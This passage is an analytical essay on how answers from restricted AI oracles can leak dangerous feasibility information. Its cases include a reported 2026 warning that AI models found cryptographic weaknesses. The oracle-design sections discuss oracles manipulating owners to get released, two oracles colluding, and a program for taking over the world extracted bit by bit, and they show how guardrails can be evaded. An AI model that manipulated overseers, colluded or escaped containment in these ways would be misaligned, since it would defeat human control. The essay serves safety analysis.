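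Models also have trouble deciding which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them for the next step. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. If that holds more widely, a short answer confirming a method could help a rival's AI as much as one helped the French physicists.

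Automation may lower the barrier of manual skill in a different way. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the instruments. The person making the request needs much less practical skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations also used only DNA and related molecules, without living cells.

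Neither chatbots nor robots of this kind provide plutonium. AI might improve the design of an enrichment plant, but the rival would still have to build it, supply it with uranium and keep it hidden for years. A rival who learns that a nuclear weapon is feasible therefore still faces most of the cost and delay, and would face less of both with a biological weapon, though the trials can't yet measure how much less. An attack on a cipher needs no rare material or manual skill, and someone with a practical method may need only a computer to use it.

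## The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. The announcements gave would-be attackers a feasibility answer, but nobody officially named an algorithm or described a method. By 5 December, outsiders had settled on a particular kind of cryptography as the one affected, and a rumour was circulating about how much weaker it had become.

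Websites and messaging apps use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and prove their identity. Most of it is either RSA, a factoring-based method from 1977, or elliptic-curve cryptography, which does the same job with shorter keys. Two of the most common curves, P-256 and Curve25519, use 256-bit keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so in 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, released its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Nobody has a quantum computer that large yet, and the industry thought it had plenty of time to switch.

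### What the agencies and the companies said

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and sets the rules for protecting American secrets, told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It called the companies' discoveries, along with the older worry about quantum computers, a significant threat. In a second statement that day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

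The NSA may have had different readers in mind. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency has secrets to keep for 75 years or more. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it learns how, so an attack that is years away already threatens those secrets.

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed the centre, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

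In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

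This was a level 3 answer because somebody had already succeeded, but it was vague about what they had done. Even so, it told rivals more than a bare yes would have. They learned to study the mathematics instead of looking for programming errors, and that they could leave the post-quantum standards alone. The word "separately" may have been the most useful. One company might have been lucky, but two successes within a few months suggest that a good enough model can find the weakness fairly reliably. In the search model, that raises both the rival's belief that success is possible and its estimate of the success rate.

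VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. In the longer text reposted by interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei adds that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies did.

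News of the pause also became public before the official warning. On 30 November, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Mark Chen had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes his list of sensitive fields: factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on discrete logarithms, but the list covers the foundations of most public-key cryptography, so a rival could not have used it to narrow its search much.

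Anthropic had been much more open about weaknesses that endangered nobody. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November the company published its work on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, and outside cryptographers judged that it posed no practical threat either. Rivals therefore already knew that AI could find new attacks. They could also compare this openness with the company's silence in December and conclude that the new findings mattered.

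### How outsiders narrowed it down

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, published an analysis on the day of the warning. The NSA had asked operators to list the cryptography in their systems and to look especially for algorithms missing from its approved lists. Its examples included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and a family of signatures that includes one built on Curve25519. Operators were therefore to look for P-256, which uses shorter keys than P-384 and P-521, although the NSA hadn't named it. RSA was not among the algorithms to look for. The NSA would accept P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys where operators could not yet switch to post-quantum signatures.

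Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum ones. He examined the phrase "immediate and widespread" too, since an attack that only a few rich organisations could afford might be immediate without being widespread.

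Bellovin read the NSA's list in much the same way, and took its continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was less specific. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects posts in which he said that the government's warning was serious, that Cloudflare had been briefed, and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He may have known that both were at risk, or preferred to give advice that was safe either way.

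On 3 December Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certain P-256 certificates. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that browsers trust. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning if any authority in the chain signs with P-256. Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google didn't explain why it singled out P-256, beyond citing the NSA's call for urgency. Any claim that the decision reveals a weakness in P-256 is an inference.

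The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) then inferred from the NSA's list, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that elliptic curves were in trouble. He later added a rumour from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. He cautioned that he didn't know the details, and that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness.

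By 5 December, people were speculating that the security of an N-bit elliptic-curve key had fallen from N/2 bits to N/3, according to *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), a post by the mathematical consultant John D. Cook. Each bit of security doubles the work an attacker must do, so a 256-bit key would have dropped from 128 bits of security to about 85 and taken about seven trillion times less work to break. Cook estimates that breaking one key would still cost about $100 million in energy, though his rough calculations ranged from $10 million to $1 billion.

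| Date | Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | Discoveries affect some cryptography in use | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | Official statement |
| 2 December | 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than thought | Valsorda | Inference |
| 3 December | Chrome will stop trusting authorities that use P-256 | Google | Official statement, no specific weakness given |
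| 3 December | P-256 is "broken" in the cryptographer's sense | Schneier's unnamed source | Rumour |
| 5 December | Two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI | Official statement |
| 5 December | A 256-bit curve gives about 85 bits of security | Cook | Rumour |

In three days, the public discussion went from a vague level 3 answer to a supposed level 5 answer, which was a number. It skipped level 4 because nobody publicly named a method.

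### How much the missing curve proves

The NSA had left P-256 off its approved list years earlier. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the agency's previous guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same choices "with or without a new attack". Nadim Kobeissi, in a post that int08h summarises, also objects that the NSA dropped P-256 a decade ago and that its omission alone is weak evidence of a new break. The cryptographer Adam Back called the speculation "Chinese whispers". Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so an algorithm missing from its list isn't necessarily insecure.

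These are all arguments that the omission has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose the NSA was certain to omit P-256 if somebody had found an attack on it, and 95% likely to omit it if nobody had. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that somebody had found an attack should then raise that to only 51%.

The objection is right about the list, but other parts of the advisory are harder to explain as old policy. Valsorda notes that the NSA now allowed operators to combine a post-quantum algorithm with Curve25519, against all its previous recommendations, because that combination is the most widely available. This is good evidence that the agency was in a hurry. It doesn't identify the weak algorithm, since the post-quantum half would still protect operators if Curve25519 were the weak one. Hurst thought the agency might be hurrying simply because AI was getting better at mathematics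 and governments take years to replace anything. The companies' later confirmation shows that specific findings were behind the warning, which Hurst had already accepted, but it doesn't show whether Valsorda chose the right curves.

The later clues may also be less independent than they look. Google recommended replacement certificates that comply with an older NSA standard, so it may just have been following the NSA. Schneier's source may have had inside knowledge or may have read Valsorda. Cook's figure of N/3 fits the NSA's preference for P-384, because it gives a 384-bit key exactly the 128 bits of security that people used to expect from a 256-bit key. The rumour would explain that match if it were true, but somebody trying to explain the NSA's preference could also have worked backwards to N/3.

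Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argues the opposite from the same omission. Wang suspects that the NSA dropped P-256 because it already knew of a weakness, and that it spoke up only once AI models could find it too. This is speculation, and in 2015 the NSA said it was changing its advice because of the coming threat from quantum computers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says that only people with access to classified information can know. If Wang is right, the NSA's 2015 change was a clue to the weakness, but attackers could not tell it from ordinary caution.

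For now, 256-bit elliptic curves are only the best guess. Wang also cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that RSA is unaffected, which would leave elliptic curves as the obvious candidate. But a rival doesn't need to be sure to decide where to look first. Suppose it thinks four kinds of cryptography are equally likely to be the weak one, and that all these clues together are three times as likely if the answer is 256-bit curves as under any other answer. Its belief in 256-bit curves then rises from 25% to 50%.

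### Why defenders needed to know

A company that finds a bug in one program can tell the program's maker privately and announce the bug after the maker fixes it. A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic algorithm can't be fixed, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, and there are too many of them to warn in secret.

Replacing cryptography is slow. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address book from forgery. The American government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without it. Britain's timetable gives organisations with valuable data or critical systems until 1 January 2031 to finish their most important post-quantum work. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to make their own move several years from now, but have brought it forward to the first half of 2027.

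Defenders can act without knowing what the weakness is. Hurst and Valsorda disagree about the curves but agree that people should move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with messages that must stay secret for years. The companies could therefore withhold the algorithm's name without making the main advice useless. But many operators can't switch at once and need to know which older algorithms to use in the meantime. The NSA had to answer them, and any list of acceptable stopgaps also gives clues about which algorithms are unacceptable. Valsorda drew his inference from this guidance, the most practical part of the advisory.

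Keeping the name secret also made things harder for defenders. Soghoian complains that people who know the details have, as he understands it, promised secrecy, while NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithm and didn't seem to address the private findings. Everyone else had to work from clues that might be wrong. Soghoian fears that a rushed replacement, without years of planning and testing, could take important systems down. Schneier was surprised that the NSA wanted people to move to post-quantum algorithms, because cryptographers have studied them for less time and AI might find more wrong with them. Valsorda is somewhat reassured by Anthropic's lattice papers, which suggest that the companies are examining the new algorithms and have found nothing worse than a theoretical attack.

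Some people seem to have acted within hours. On 3 December, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to safer address formats, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, but on Cook's figures a thief would have had to spend at least $10 million to steal the coins in one wallet, which were worth only about $2.2 million at a price of about $43,300 per bitcoin. The owners may still have been wise to move their coins, because attacks on cryptography tend to get cheaper as people improve them.

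### Would slowing the research have helped?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) separates how to disclose a discovery from whether to slow research, two decisions that the word "pause" tends to conflate. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, because defenders need time to respond, but she opposes slowing research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, and that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar ones. Cryptography has also become trustworthy by surviving open attempts to break it.

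Anthropic and OpenAI quoted Goldwasser's argument in their own defence the next day. Both companies have an obvious interest in continuing the work, and Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Still, the case supports her argument. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third with a similar model could probably do it too. The twin refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggest the same.

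Her argument does not show that a pause would be useless, because a pause could still delay a discovery it cannot prevent. Groves, too, had expected secrecy only to slow the Soviet bomb, not to stop it. Schneier thinks OpenAI's halt on cryptography would help for "a few months", until openly available models catch up. That would cover a good part of the just under seven months that Anthropic and OpenAI had left to finish their own migration, but very little of the four years that remain on Britain's timetable.

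A pause also delays defenders in learning what they need to replace. If the companies had stopped looking in the spring, the NSA might not have been able to warn anyone in December, and an adversary could have found the weakness while everyone still trusted the old algorithms. The best time for a pause is therefore after the first discovery, when defenders already know they must replace those algorithms and further work would mainly make the attack easier. The government asked for a pause at roughly that point, though by then rivals could learn from the request that there was something to find.

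As with the famous mathematics problems, the news was less useful to rivals who could easily try anyway. Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, reports that Prince said the day before the news that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics protecting the internet, and anyone who had followed the autumn's proofs could have guessed as much. VandeHei's remark about computing power suggests that at least part of the work requires a lot of it, but doesn't distinguish between what is needed to find an attack and what is needed to run one.

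### Nobody has published the weakness

As of 6 December 2026, no one appears to have published the weakness or announced that they found it after the warning. On 4 December, int08h wrote that no public paper explained what was happening to P-256, and none has come to light since.

It is not very informative to compare the four days since the NSA's warning with the four days OpenAI took to get from a rumour to a Navier–Stokes proof. A mathematician who solves a famous problem wants everyone to know, but an intelligence service that found this weakness would keep it secret and use it to read other people's messages. The two companies known to have models capable of finding it are also adding safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks.

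## What restricted-output oracle designs prevent and what they leave

Researchers designed the limits on restricted-output oracles to prevent manipulation, so each design needs a separate check for leaks, however short its answers. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld both the name of the weak algorithm and their methods, yet outsiders soon had a leading guess about which algorithm it was.

| Design | What comes out | What it should prevent | Reply to "Can X be done?" |
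|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | One answer from a short approved list | An answer that gets the oracle released | Yes or no |
| Counterfactual oracle | An answer of any length | Any reward for influencing readers | The chance of success if nobody reads the answer |
| Yes/no oracle with resets | One word, after which the oracle forgets everything | Manipulation spread over many answers | Yes or no |
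| Scientist AI | A probability | Hidden goals | A probability, unless a guardrail blocks it |

### A list of approved answers

In the low-bandwidth design, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the oracle a list of permitted answers. The owner asks a question, the oracle picks an answer, and after a fixed period, called an episode, the owner scores the answer against what happened. In their example, the oracle has to pick from a list of companies the one whose shares will do best over the next week. The best performer earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0, so with ten companies the fourth best earns 0.67. The reward must depend only on the current episode, because otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

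The looser version, which permits any message shorter than the shortest harmful one, depends on what counts as harm. A message that persuades someone to open the box may have to be long, but one that leads a rival to start a weapons programme can be a single bit. In an earlier example, one yes from a careful oracle raised a rival's belief from 1 in 1,000 to about 91%, which was enough to start a search. The rule would then permit only messages shorter than one bit, which means an answer that is the same every time. So the designers must either allow the harmful message or get no information from the oracle.

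Approving the answers in advance doesn't solve this, because whether "yes" is harmless depends on the question. The designers would have to approve each question together with both possible answers.

An unrestricted oracle might tell rivals how to build a weapon. Limiting it to one-word answers prevents this, because a single word can't convey a design unless the question already describes it.

The need to score answers also pushes the owner of such an oracle from level 1 questions towards level 2 questions, which include a budget and a date and are much more useful to a rival. The owner can't easily score an answer to a level 1 question such as "Is this weapon possible?", because there may be no way to look up the truth when the episode ends. They can score an answer to "Will a team with £5 million build one within three years?" if they pay a team to try. They also have to try some of the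 projects the oracle rejects, or they will never catch a wrong "no".

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions whose answers can make themselves true, such as a share tip that sends investors rushing to buy. They prefer questions whose right answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Feasibility questions pass this test, since a yes doesn't change the laws of physics. But the answer is then as accurate for an eavesdropper as for the owner.

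*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful information out of restricted-output oracles without increasing risk. In one example, a million AI safety projects need money. The owner asks the oracle which team to fund, funds a second team at random, and rewards the oracle if its choice does better over the year. A rival could narrow the million candidates to two by watching who gets the money. Such a leak might even do good in safety research, but if the candidates were possible weapons, the rival would have only two designs left to investigate.

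### An answer that earns nothing from its readers

The counterfactual oracle can give long answers because Armstrong and O'Rourke's design removes its motive to manipulate readers, though not its ability to. Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance, say 1%, of an "erasure", in which a device hides the answer from everyone. After an erasure, an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. It can get a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so persuading a reader doesn't increase its reward.

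The oracle also does best under the scoring rule by answering honestly. Suppose it is asked whether an attempt to build some device will succeed, and the true chance is 70%. Success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and the penalty is the square of the error. The oracle's expected penalty is lowest, at 0.21, if it answers 0.7. If it answers 1, the expected penalty is 0.30.

Many of a counterfactual oracle's answers describe a world slightly different from ours, in which nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. A company that would have made a profit of 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicts 6, because investors and customers react. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw its answer, but it kept making errors when people did. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*,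 Heitzig (2026) objects to counterfactual questions because anyone who has read the answer knows that the assumption behind it is false.

That flaw might have given some protection against eavesdroppers, but it disappears for feasibility questions, because whether a device can work doesn't depend on who reads the answer. Heitzig's alternative reports a set of probabilities when several could come true once announced, as when a startup succeeds because its investors hear that it will. When the announcement makes no difference, as with feasibility, the set contains only one number, the same one the counterfactual oracle would give.

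The design is also awkward in practice because someone must be ready to test the oracle's answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Likewise, a government that wants an honest answer about a weapon must be ready to try building it. It would have to do so for only about one question in a hundred, but each time it would be starting a weapons programme to score the oracle's answer.

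Under this reward, the oracle has no incentive to protect its readers from dangerous answers, for the same reason that it has no incentive to deceive them.

### A probability instead of a yes

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to fit the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the answering part, the Predictor, in more detail. Users give it a true-or-false statement and any background to assume, and it returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data distinguish "somebody wrote X" from "X is true", so that it learns to judge claims instead of imitating the people who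 make them. The training never rewards it for what happens after people read its answers.

This indifference to consequences is meant to keep the Predictor's estimates honest, but it also prevents the Predictor from concealing dangerous information. The training is supposed to rule out lowering an estimate for a weapon to protect people.

A rival can learn more from a probability than from a yes. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average, whereas a probability rounded to one of 100 values can carry up to 6.6 bits. Suppose a yes/no oracle answers yes whenever it rates something more likely than not. A rival that hears a yes assumes a 75% chance that the weapon is feasible, and one that hears a no assumes 5%. A rival that hears a probability adopts it. With the success rate, prize and cost used earlier, the rival searches only while its belief is above 10%.

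| Probability the system would give | Yes/no answer | Years of failure before giving up, after the yes/no answer | Years of failure before giving up, after the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | never starts | 4.1 |
| 55% | Yes | 16.5 | 12.0 |
| 97% | Yes | 16.5 | 28.4 |

The 20% case is the most worrying, because a "no" would have kept the rival out, while an honest estimate of 20% brings it in. At 55%, the number does less harm than a bare yes, which would have made the rival overconfident. If the system is calibrated, so that about 90% of its 90% predictions come true, the rival also doesn't have to work out how much to discount a yes, because the number already accounts for the system's uncertainty.

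A rival can learn more from several probabilities than from one. Because the Predictor accepts background assumptions, its owner can ask for the chance of success with each of eight methods or each of five budgets. A rival who sees the results can compare them to learn which method to try and how much to spend.

Explanations could be even worse. The system can return the intermediate statements behind a probability so that people can check its reasoning for deception. If it gives a weapon a high chance of being feasible, a good explanation may well include a method for building it, which would make the explanation a level 4 answer.

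Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help researchers answer a feasibility question, namely whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. If it put the chance at 90% and that estimate leaked without the method, every company in the race would have an argument for carrying on, including those with no idea how to make such an agent safe. An estimate of 2% might help persuade governments to stop those companies, so publishing it could be the safer choice.

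### Can a guardrail catch a dangerous truth?

One component of Scientist AI is meant to account for what people might do with an answer. The 2025 paper suggests running a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the first copy's answer might cause harm. In the 2026 version, a guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a harmful event too much. People choose the event, and if they choose "a rival builds this weapon", the guardrail at least addresses the right danger, unlike either of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs.

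The guardrail can still miss information that leaks gradually over several answers. Suppose it blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of a rival weapon by 1.65 or more. An answer that raises the chance from 10% to 15% multiplies the odds by 1.59, so it gets through. Five answers that each multiply the odds by 1.59 would raise the chance from 10% to 53%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest a risk budget for the whole series but leave the details to future work.

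They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, though they note that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. The cryptography warning was such a case, since defenders who heard nothing would have kept trusting the old algorithms. If a guardrail blocks only dangerous answers, a rival can infer from a refusal that the answer was dangerous, although Heitzig treats a refusal as a baseline that carries no information.

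The guardrail also depends on the Predictor's ability to foresee leaks and rivals' reactions, which American forecasters found very hard after Hiroshima. Heitzig suggests using a range of harm estimates and deciding by the highest, which would make the guardrail more cautious when nobody knows how a rival will react. It would also block more answers the owner could have used safely.

A true yes about a weapon can cause harm in one answer, without any mistake. The 2026 paper's main safety proof concerns a different kind of harm, in which a faulty Predictor underestimates danger many times in a coordinated way. For example, suppose a mental-health chatbot has 100 users, each with 100 critical moments. To harm them all, the Predictor guarding it would have to make 10,000 matching mistakes. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, independently of the others, only one in 10^20,000 would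 make them all.

### Twenty questions

A series of k yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2^k possibilities, so 20 answers can pick one from 1,048,576. Suppose a device has four settings with 32 possible values each, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations works. A laboratory that tested one combination a day would need about 1,400 years on average to find it. With an oracle, it would need 20 questions, starting with "Is the right value of the first setting above 16?"

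The laboratory must already know which settings matter, and each question must split the remaining combinations in half. If each answer independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong. But the laboratory would discover the error when it tested the result, and could then check the earlier answers with differently worded questions.

Resetting the oracle doesn't keep its answers from rivals. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) considers a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord for an oracle that can only answer yes or no and forgets everything after each answer. Sarma and Hay explain that resets are meant to stop an oracle from manipulating its users over a series of questions. A reset clears the oracle's memory but not the users' notes, which a rival can steal.

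A commenter on the forum LessWrong, spenser n, imagines somebody using a yes/no oracle to obtain a program for taking over the world, one bit at a time, much as 514 answers could reveal a SHA-256 collision. A one-kilobyte program would take about 8,200 questions, or a little over two hours at one question a second. The case is contrived, and an owner would surely notice the questions, but it shows that limiting each answer doesn't limit the total information someone can get from the oracle.

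Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a smaller version, in which an owner who trusts messages of up to five bits has a question with 1,024 possible answers and asks two oracles for five bits each. The oracles might collude, each supplying half of a message that gets them both released. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise verifying the first half before asking for the second, which works well against false answers. But if the true answer is the harmful one, the check only makes it more useful to a rival, who now has ten verified bits.

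### Safe from what?

Defenders of these designs can fairly reply that nobody intended them to deal with true but dangerous answers, so leaving that danger in place doesn't mean they have failed. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried about escape, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which people misuse an honest Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, in which other, partly independent controls supplement the Predictor's judgements.

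But anyone who accepts this reply should also say what a yes/no oracle is safe from when calling it safe. Whether a question is safe to ask depends on who will learn the answer and what they could do with it. Most questions would be harmless even if everyone learned the answers, but questions about new weapons or weaknesses in widely used cryptography often wouldn't be.

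## Ways to use a feasibility answer without revealing it

A government that asks its oracle whether a new weapon is feasible can order everyone who hears the answer to keep quiet, but rivals can still watch what the government does. The answer is worth having only if it might change those actions. If the government would act the same way after a yes as after a no, its actions reveal nothing, but it also had no reason to ask.

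Suppose the oracle never makes mistakes, and its owner starts a visible protection programme 80% of the time after a yes and 10% of the time after a no, since it sometimes has other reasons. The programme is then eight times as likely to start after a yes as after a no. A rival that had given the weapon a 2% chance of being feasible would raise that to 14% on seeing the programme start, which is above the 10% at which the rival in the earlier search model begins work. To keep that rival out, the owner could start the programme after at most 54% of yeses. If the rival began work at 5%, the limit would be about 26%.

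### Deciding before anyone knows the answer

The owner can avoid the problem by not asking the question. A guardrail that withholds dangerous answers can give them away by refusing, but a committee that screens questions beforehand doesn't know the answers, so its refusals can't reveal them. Its refusals can still reveal that somebody thought a question was worth asking, and a leaked list of forbidden questions would show rivals where to look. It is therefore safer for the committee to rule out broad subjects than to name particular weapons.

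An owner that screens out a question gives up whatever it would have gained from the answer. Suppose acting on a yes would be worth 20 to the owner, but it would lose 100 if the yes reached a rival. If a no would neither help nor harm the owner, whether or not it leaked, the question is worth asking only when the chance of a yes leaking is below 20%. This threshold stays the same even if a yes is unlikely, because that reduces the expected gain and the expected harm by the same proportion.

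Somebody must also have the job of weighing the harm. American physicists tried to give that job to a regulator when a company wanted to enrich uranium with lasers. Today's commercial plants use centrifuges, which exploit the slight difference in mass between uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238. Laser enrichment uses light tuned to excite only one of the two isotopes. According to Slakey and Cohen, more than 20 countries, including South Korea and Iran, had experimented with it over two decades without much success. Then an Australian company developed a laser process called SILEX, and Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), a consortium that included General Electric-Hitachi, planned to use it at a commercial plant in North Carolina.

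A yes helps a rival country most if it has already tried the method and given up, since it has some of the skills and may have stopped only because it doubted the method would work.

In November 2010 Francis Slakey petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on behalf of the American Physical Society. The NRC's *Francis Slakey on Behalf of the American Physical Society; Receipt of Petition* (2010) explains that he wanted every company applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant to assess whether the plant might help nuclear weapons spread. The petitioners feared that laser plants would be small and hard to detect, and that commercial success would itself attract countries that wanted a bomb.

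Alexander Glaser, then at Princeton, made the second argument most clearly in *Comment on FR Doc # 2010-32242* (2011). He called the knowledge that something works on a practical scale "one of the greatest motivators behind technology choices", and added that countries tend to copy what the advanced world uses, often when better alternatives exist. A letter from arms control experts, published by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a 1999 American government assessment that similarly judged that "success with SILEX would renew interest in laser enrichment", including among countries looking for an easier route to bomb material. The government had therefore recognised the hazard eleven years before the petition, but still let the technology into the country.

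In *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), the NRC refused the petition, which had drawn comments from 2,389 people, most of whom sent identical emails in support. It wrote that whether a licence might show that a technology is feasible "is not a consideration in the NRC licensing process". It said that the President, Congress and the State Department were responsible for policy on the spread of weapons, and that a company had no intelligence service to judge the risk. The NRC also argued that a licence wouldn't necessarily lead other countries to copy the technology, since they would also need money, expertise and political will, and that its own rules kept the classified design details secret.

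The point about money and political will is fair, since few countries have nuclear weapons. But keeping the design secret doesn't address Glaser's worry, which was about the news that the plant worked. The NRC may also have been right that diplomats could judge this better than a licensing office. But the 1999 assessment came long before anyone could know whether the process would succeed commercially, and the experts complained that no later step included a formal reassessment. The NRC had licensed the North Carolina plant in September 2012, while the petition was still pending. *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013) records one concession: the commissioners told their staff to review periodically whether the rules could meet new proliferation challenges.

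No commercial plant followed that licence. General Electric-Hitachi withdrew in April 2016 and the project stalled. Ryan Snyder, quoted in Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016), saw this as a second chance to think about the risks. He expected laser enrichment to spread, as gaseous diffusion and centrifuges had, once somebody had shown that it worked commercially.

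On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed another GLE plant, at Paducah in Kentucky. The company has completed a large-scale demonstration of the technology but has not yet made a final decision to invest, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). Mercer's *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (2026) gives a cost of $1.76 billion and a 2030 target for commercial production.

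Sixteen years after the petition, the commercial success that the physicists feared hasn't happened. The 2012 licence was poor evidence that it would, which partly supports the NRC's position. A plant running at a profit would be much stronger evidence, so a review of what other countries could learn from it should come before the investment decision.

### Telling fewer people

An owner that does ask can limit who hears the answer. If each person who knows it has a 2% chance per year of accidentally revealing it, three people have a 74% chance of keeping the secret for five years, but a hundred people have only a 13% chance of keeping it for one year.

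A small circle can use the answer for decisions that need few people, such as choosing which of several secret studies to fund, but it can't build a factory or replace a country's encryption. It is also more likely to act on a mistake, because fewer experts can check the answer. Kurchatov had this problem with the stolen American papers.

The owner can let more people work on a project without telling them why, but those workers can often guess the reason from what they are building. If the owner stops its experts from publishing, outsiders may notice that the papers have stopped, as Flerov did in 1942.

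### The foil that both sides kept in store

Another way to hide an answer is to wait before using it, but Britain lost bombers by doing so in the Second World War. Strips of metal foil half as long as a radar's wavelength reflect its signal strongly, so a falling bundle of them looks like an aircraft on the screen. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple figured out how to hide airplanes from enemy radar* (2023), one American packet could look as big as a B-17.

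In early 1942 the British researcher Joan Curran worked out how aircraft could drop the foil, which the British code-named Window. Frederick Lindemann, the government's leading scientific adviser, warned that the Luftwaffe would quickly copy it and could then bomb Britain more easily. The commands that defended Britain's skies opposed using it for the same reason. The War Cabinet agreed to use it on 15 July 1943, according to History Learning Site, and the RAF first dropped the foil over Hamburg on the night of 24 July, nearly a year and a half after Curran's work.

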